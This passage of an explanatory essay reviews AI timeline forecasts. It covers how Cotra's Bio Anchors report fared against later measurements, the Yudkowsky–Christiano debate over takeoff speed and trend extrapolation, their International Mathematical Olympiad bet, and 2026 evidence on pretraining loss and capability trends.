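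Karnofsky also points out that his own median was forty years, while several people he knew had used the report and arrived at fifteen or fewer. So people can use the model without arriving at thirty. But if sensible people can get such different dates from it, the dates depend heavily on the inputs they choose, which is close to what Yudkowsky suspected.

The historical record also counts less against biological forecasts than Yudkowsky suggests. His main example of a failed one is Moravec's, and other commenters took up Christiano's objection that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. One cited a passage in *Mind Children* headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. Another, who had skimmed the book, thought that the forty years referred to computing power on a personal computer, and that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty. The writer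 Gwern Branwen added that Moravec thought researchers needed cheap compute before the real work could start. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, as his first date came to look less likely.

If the commenters are right about the 1988 book, Moravec's forecast hasn't failed yet. Karnofsky thinks even 2010 to 2020 would have been an impressive guess in 1988, when nobody had a roadmap for building such a machine. If transformative AI arrives in the next few decades, "a few decades" was a fairly good forecast for much of the time people were making it.

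### What happened after 2020

In 2026, Alexander returned to the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which calls the report's 2050s timeline no longer plausible and attributes the error mainly to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Alexander relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra's report and of Tom Davidson's 2023 update with measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently algorithms use it, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but she had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, and it had grown about 200% a year.

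Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she expected progress on a transformative task to be harder. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered. Even a 16-month halving time would have been too slow, since it implies that efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year and the true figure was threefold.

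GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020. From there, effective compute reaches 10^33 in 2038 if it grows 3.6-fold a year, or in 2030 if it grows 10.7-fold. Crox also got 2030 when he put the measured rates into Davidson's version.

This partly supports Yudkowsky. The estimate that proved wrong was the one he had mocked as adjustable, and it concerned the growth of knowledge, one of the two factors in his model of timing that he said nobody could graph. The error also ran in the direction he expected. But he had argued for throwing the whole model away, and Alexander finds that correcting the algorithmic figure alone would have brought it very close to current forecasts. Cotra couldn't have made that correction with the same confidence in 2020, because the measurements come from the years after her report. Still, only two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety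 organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought that she was overconfident because she used single fixed values for such rates.

The new paradigm that Yudkowsky described hadn't appeared when Alexander wrote his review. Around 2024, AI companies began letting models use much more compute while answering a question. Alexander considers this important but too small a change to count as the new paradigm. He does think Yudkowsky made a sound argument that AI would arrive before 2050, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or something better would replace it. So far, deep learning seems to be succeeding quickly.

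Yudkowsky made one prediction about the path that we can now test. Before GPT-4 existed, he wrote that he "mostly" suspected the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the gradient descent of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He suspected it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Alexander reports that the scaling laws have mostly held, and that by early 2026 models could do many tasks that take people hours and were approaching tasks that take a full day.

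This is an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's suspicion, because companies changed both the architecture and the training, and nobody has trained the exact GPT design at the size he described. Still, anyone who had relied on his suspicion would have badly underestimated what deep learning was about to do. The suspicion was also his reason for denying that Cotra had found an upper bound, and Karnofsky's guess on that question has held up better.

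In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median to about 2040 and recalled that the model's results had roughly matched her overall view in 2020. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) still maintained that Open Philanthropy's AI timelines had been bad and had controlled funding, and he invited readers to prove him wrong.

Some forecasters still base their timelines on the compute AI will need, but no longer estimate that compute from biology. As *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains, the AI Futures Project's model uses the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that can replace a company's programmers. The forecast dates still change quickly. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from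 late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Others still give dates close to Cotra's. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate record) said 2047. This panel was forecasting a different milestone from the previous group and answered about six months earlier, but those differences probably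 don't account for a gap of about twenty years.

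## Whether the path can be forecast

Forecasters who predict when advanced AI will arrive from compute, or from the length of the coding tasks AI can finish, are extending trend lines. Christiano thinks this usually works better than other ways of forecasting. Yudkowsky thinks that trends hold until something breaks them, and that people can't tell in advance which ones will hold. They argued about this in 2021, mostly in discussing takeoff, the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. In a conversation with them published that November, Cotra looked for a testable disagreement between the two.

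### Four years or one

Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. So his "slow" takeoff would still be extremely fast, and he remarked that most people would call the four-year doubling "the end times".

He reasons that an AI able to improve itself to overwhelming power in two hours will come after one that would need two years, and probably years after it. He imagines a graph of how long each year's AI would take to do this without human help, and suggests the time might halve annually. For a long while, people would do the research faster than AI. Once AI was faster, the time it took to double its output might fall from a year to six months and then to three.

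Yudkowsky agrees that the two-year system comes first, but he doubts that it comes much earlier. He thinks that a system below some threshold can't improve itself like this however long it runs, and that GPT-3 couldn't do it even with a billion times more running time. He also doesn't expect earlier systems to transform the economy. He argues that a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is almost worthless on existing roads, and that having 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium gives you less than 10% of its impact.

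Cotra described the difference using Christiano's graph, in which the time an AI needs drops at some point from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expects that first finite number to be small, while Christiano expects it to be large and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

### What each man inferred from Go

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo as a shock. Superforecasters had given it a 20% chance of winning the match, and he doesn't recall people in the field announcing a year earlier that programs were about to reach professional strength.

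Christiano thinks the first AlphaGo was close to the trend. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 (a stone is a unit of playing strength worth about 230 Elo points). The version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional was four or five stones stronger than the best programs from four years earlier, and about one of those stones came from extra computing power.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, fits the earlier trend much less well. By DeepMind's figures, it was about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. That gain took five years, but would have taken 16 at the earlier rate of 200 points a year. Christiano first guessed that AlphaGo Zero was five or six years ahead of the trend, then recalculated and settled on about ten.

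Christiano explains the jump in Go by how little anyone had invested in it. The first serious team found easy gains, whereas translation and image recognition, which many people work on, had improved through "a long slog". He expects the AI that transforms the economy to come from a similarly crowded field. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the graph's unit of playing strength in hindsight, because they made the line look straight. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

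That answers the suspicion about hindsight. But a trend line that was right about AlphaGo and off by ten years on the next version would have been a poor guide to progress in Go. Yudkowsky said he would have been impressed only if Christiano had predicted the result beforehand.

Christiano also asked for an example, other than nuclear weapons, of a technology that had arrived as suddenly as Yudkowsky expected AGI to. Yudkowsky suggested the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky then said that he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different", which is why it worries him more than coal, bombs or viruses do. If AGI is different, past technologies can't provide much evidence for his view of takeoff.

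### Scoring a forecast that has no date

Yudkowsky treated cases like AlphaGo as evidence that Christiano's way of thinking keeps failing. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could only claim a better record if the two of them had made different predictions. If they would have made the same predictions about everything before the end, he argued, ordinary events before then couldn't count in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including the economic value of coding models and wages in various industries.

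An observer comparing two forecasters should shift trust between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If both gave it 70%, the observer's relative trust in them should stay the same. In comments on their earlier discussion, Christiano described what a usable disagreement would look like. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five unrelated surprises a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If none happens, the odds shift in Christiano's favour by a factor of about 2.4. If exactly one happens, they shift in Yudkowsky's favour by a factor of two.

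Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano both extend straight lines when they can, so he would expect them to agree about the near future. "I don't think I know numbers," he said. He expects some trends to break upwards but can't say which, just as he couldn't have named Go in 2015. He would rather buy something like insurance on a whole portfolio of trends. He also thought Christiano, who finds the world more orderly, should be the one making narrow predictions. Christiano said they would have a bet once Yudkowsky gave him any way to count how often things break upwards.

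Yudkowsky's position is consistent, but we can't learn from a run of normal years whether he is right. The forecast "AGI eventually" has the same problem, since no year without AGI can refute it. To score it, a forecaster has to add a claim about how likely AGI is in a given period. For example, if the forecast gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving each year, the chance of 30 years passing without it is about 40%, so such a wait would be mild evidence against the forecast.

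Christiano made a related complaint in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that calling a method a failure requires comparing it with an alternative, and that biology-based forecasts had a fairly good track record. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that a critique does not have to offer a full method of its own.

Habryka seems right about critiques of reasoning, since dating AGI by the brain's power consumption is a bad idea even if nobody has a better one. But "never works" is a claim about results. If every method misses by decades and Moravec's misses by the least, someone who has to plan around a date should still start with Moravec's.

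### Cotra's search for a difference

Cotra thought that two such different views should imply different predictions about something before 2030. Yudkowsky presented his view as the more uncertain one, but she said it was narrower in one respect, because he was more confident that powerful AGI would come soon. She asked whether coding models would first double or quadruple programmers' productivity, whether good hardware and software researchers would earn $20 million a year, and whether anybody would train a model with ten trillion parameters. She also asked whether he would bet on AI beating the trend on MATH, a set of competition problems, or on a basket of six such tests. He wouldn't bet unless he knew that Christiano's forecast differed from the one he would have made.

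Yudkowsky did predict that the time between a program first managing a narrow task and surpassing the best humans at it would keep shrinking. Christiano also expected these intervals to last years rather than decades, so without exact numbers the prediction didn't distinguish their views.

Cotra made more progress by asking about evolution. Yudkowsky said his view of takeoff would change if humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly by growing bigger brains, as Christiano believes they did. Yudkowsky argues that large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than we can, so if size were enough, they should have become intelligent first. Cotra pointed out that this shows only that better algorithms appeared somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not that they appeared between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky conceded that his model didn't require the second claim in the same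 way as the first.

Yudkowsky also said it would favour his side if GPT-style systems stalled and needed a new architecture to get much further. Christiano thought it was silly to set the bar at a single innovation, since engineers had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky didn't count those changes. He declined to say which innovations would count, because he didn't want to help anyone find them, so outsiders had no clear way to settle the point.

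Their remaining disagreements would mostly show up very late. Yudkowsky later listed three things he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and the four-year doubling. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he didn't expect programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect the $10 trillion to be spent before the danger from AI had already arrived. A bet on growth is also awkward because Yudkowsky could hardly collect until the world was about to end.

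### The Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one disagreement with a deadline, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under its time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

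Christiano set a rule for choosing the hardest problem. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

Yudkowsky won the gold-medal part of the bet. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that its model had two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without tools or internet. Early in the discussion, both men had mentioned the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter reading, which required the AI to be built before the contest. The market resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

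The other part was settled in Christiano's favor. In 2025, neither model solved problem 6, which counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics. Google DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 in 2024, when hardly any of the human contestants did. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the systems failed to solve it.

Both men had thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice Christiano's probability, so he earned one "bit" of credit. An observer who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. Christiano agreed in the comments that doubling anybody's trust would be unreasonable, because neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

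Christiano said in advance that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he didn't expect to learn much from it about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the contest happened to be a poor test, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved.

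### Yudkowsky's record

The rest of Yudkowsky's forecasting record is mixed, and one Olympiad result doesn't outweigh it. His 1999 estimate that an AI "transcendence" would come in 2020 was wrong. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in 2022 that people were deferring too much to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. He cited early failures, including a forecast of disaster from nanotechnology and Yudkowsky's belief that his own small team might build AGI by about 2010.

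In his defence, Yudkowsky made these forecasts when he was very young and later gave up much of the thinking behind them. He also claims credit for seeing early that AGI would matter, and says events have fit his views better than those of the economist Robin Hanson, whom he debated in 2008 on the speed of takeoff. Christiano disputes the more recent part of the record, and says GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's.

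Yudkowsky's early mistakes fit his present view that nobody can predict when AI developments will happen. But he was confident when he made them, so they are also a reason not to accept his predictions about outcomes just because he is confident now.

### Has progress been smooth?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen (here, OpenAI's own code). Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluator METR, and two colleagues fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At those rates it fell further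 in the next nine months than in the previous three years.

Extending the old trend line in 2025 would have produced a badly wrong forecast for 2026. This looks like the kind of break Yudkowsky expects, but there are more ordinary explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

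Loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale.

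Measures of what models can do changed pace at a different time from OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looks at the companies separately and finds that the pace doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, and was roughly steady before and after. The index shows no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output.

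In 2024 the capabilities index departed from its trend while OpenAI's loss kept following its own trend, and in 2026 the reverse happened. A forecaster would have had to know beforehand which trend would hold, and this is Yudkowsky's complaint about relying on them. When OpenAI published its graph, he remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on it.

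But a doubling of speed, with steady progress before and after, is much closer to what Christiano expects than to a leap from harmless to overwhelming. On balance, the evidence favours Yudkowsky on how far to trust a single trend, and slightly favours Christiano on how AI has improved so far. It is weak evidence about takeoff itself, because Yudkowsky also expected things to look fairly normal until near the end.

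The four-year doubling may turn out to be a better test. World output would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and it is growing nowhere near that fast. The AI Futures Project thinks AI is about as likely as not to beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If it does, and the economy then takes off quickly, there won't be time for a four-year doubling first. Christiano would then be wrong about the economy even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly.
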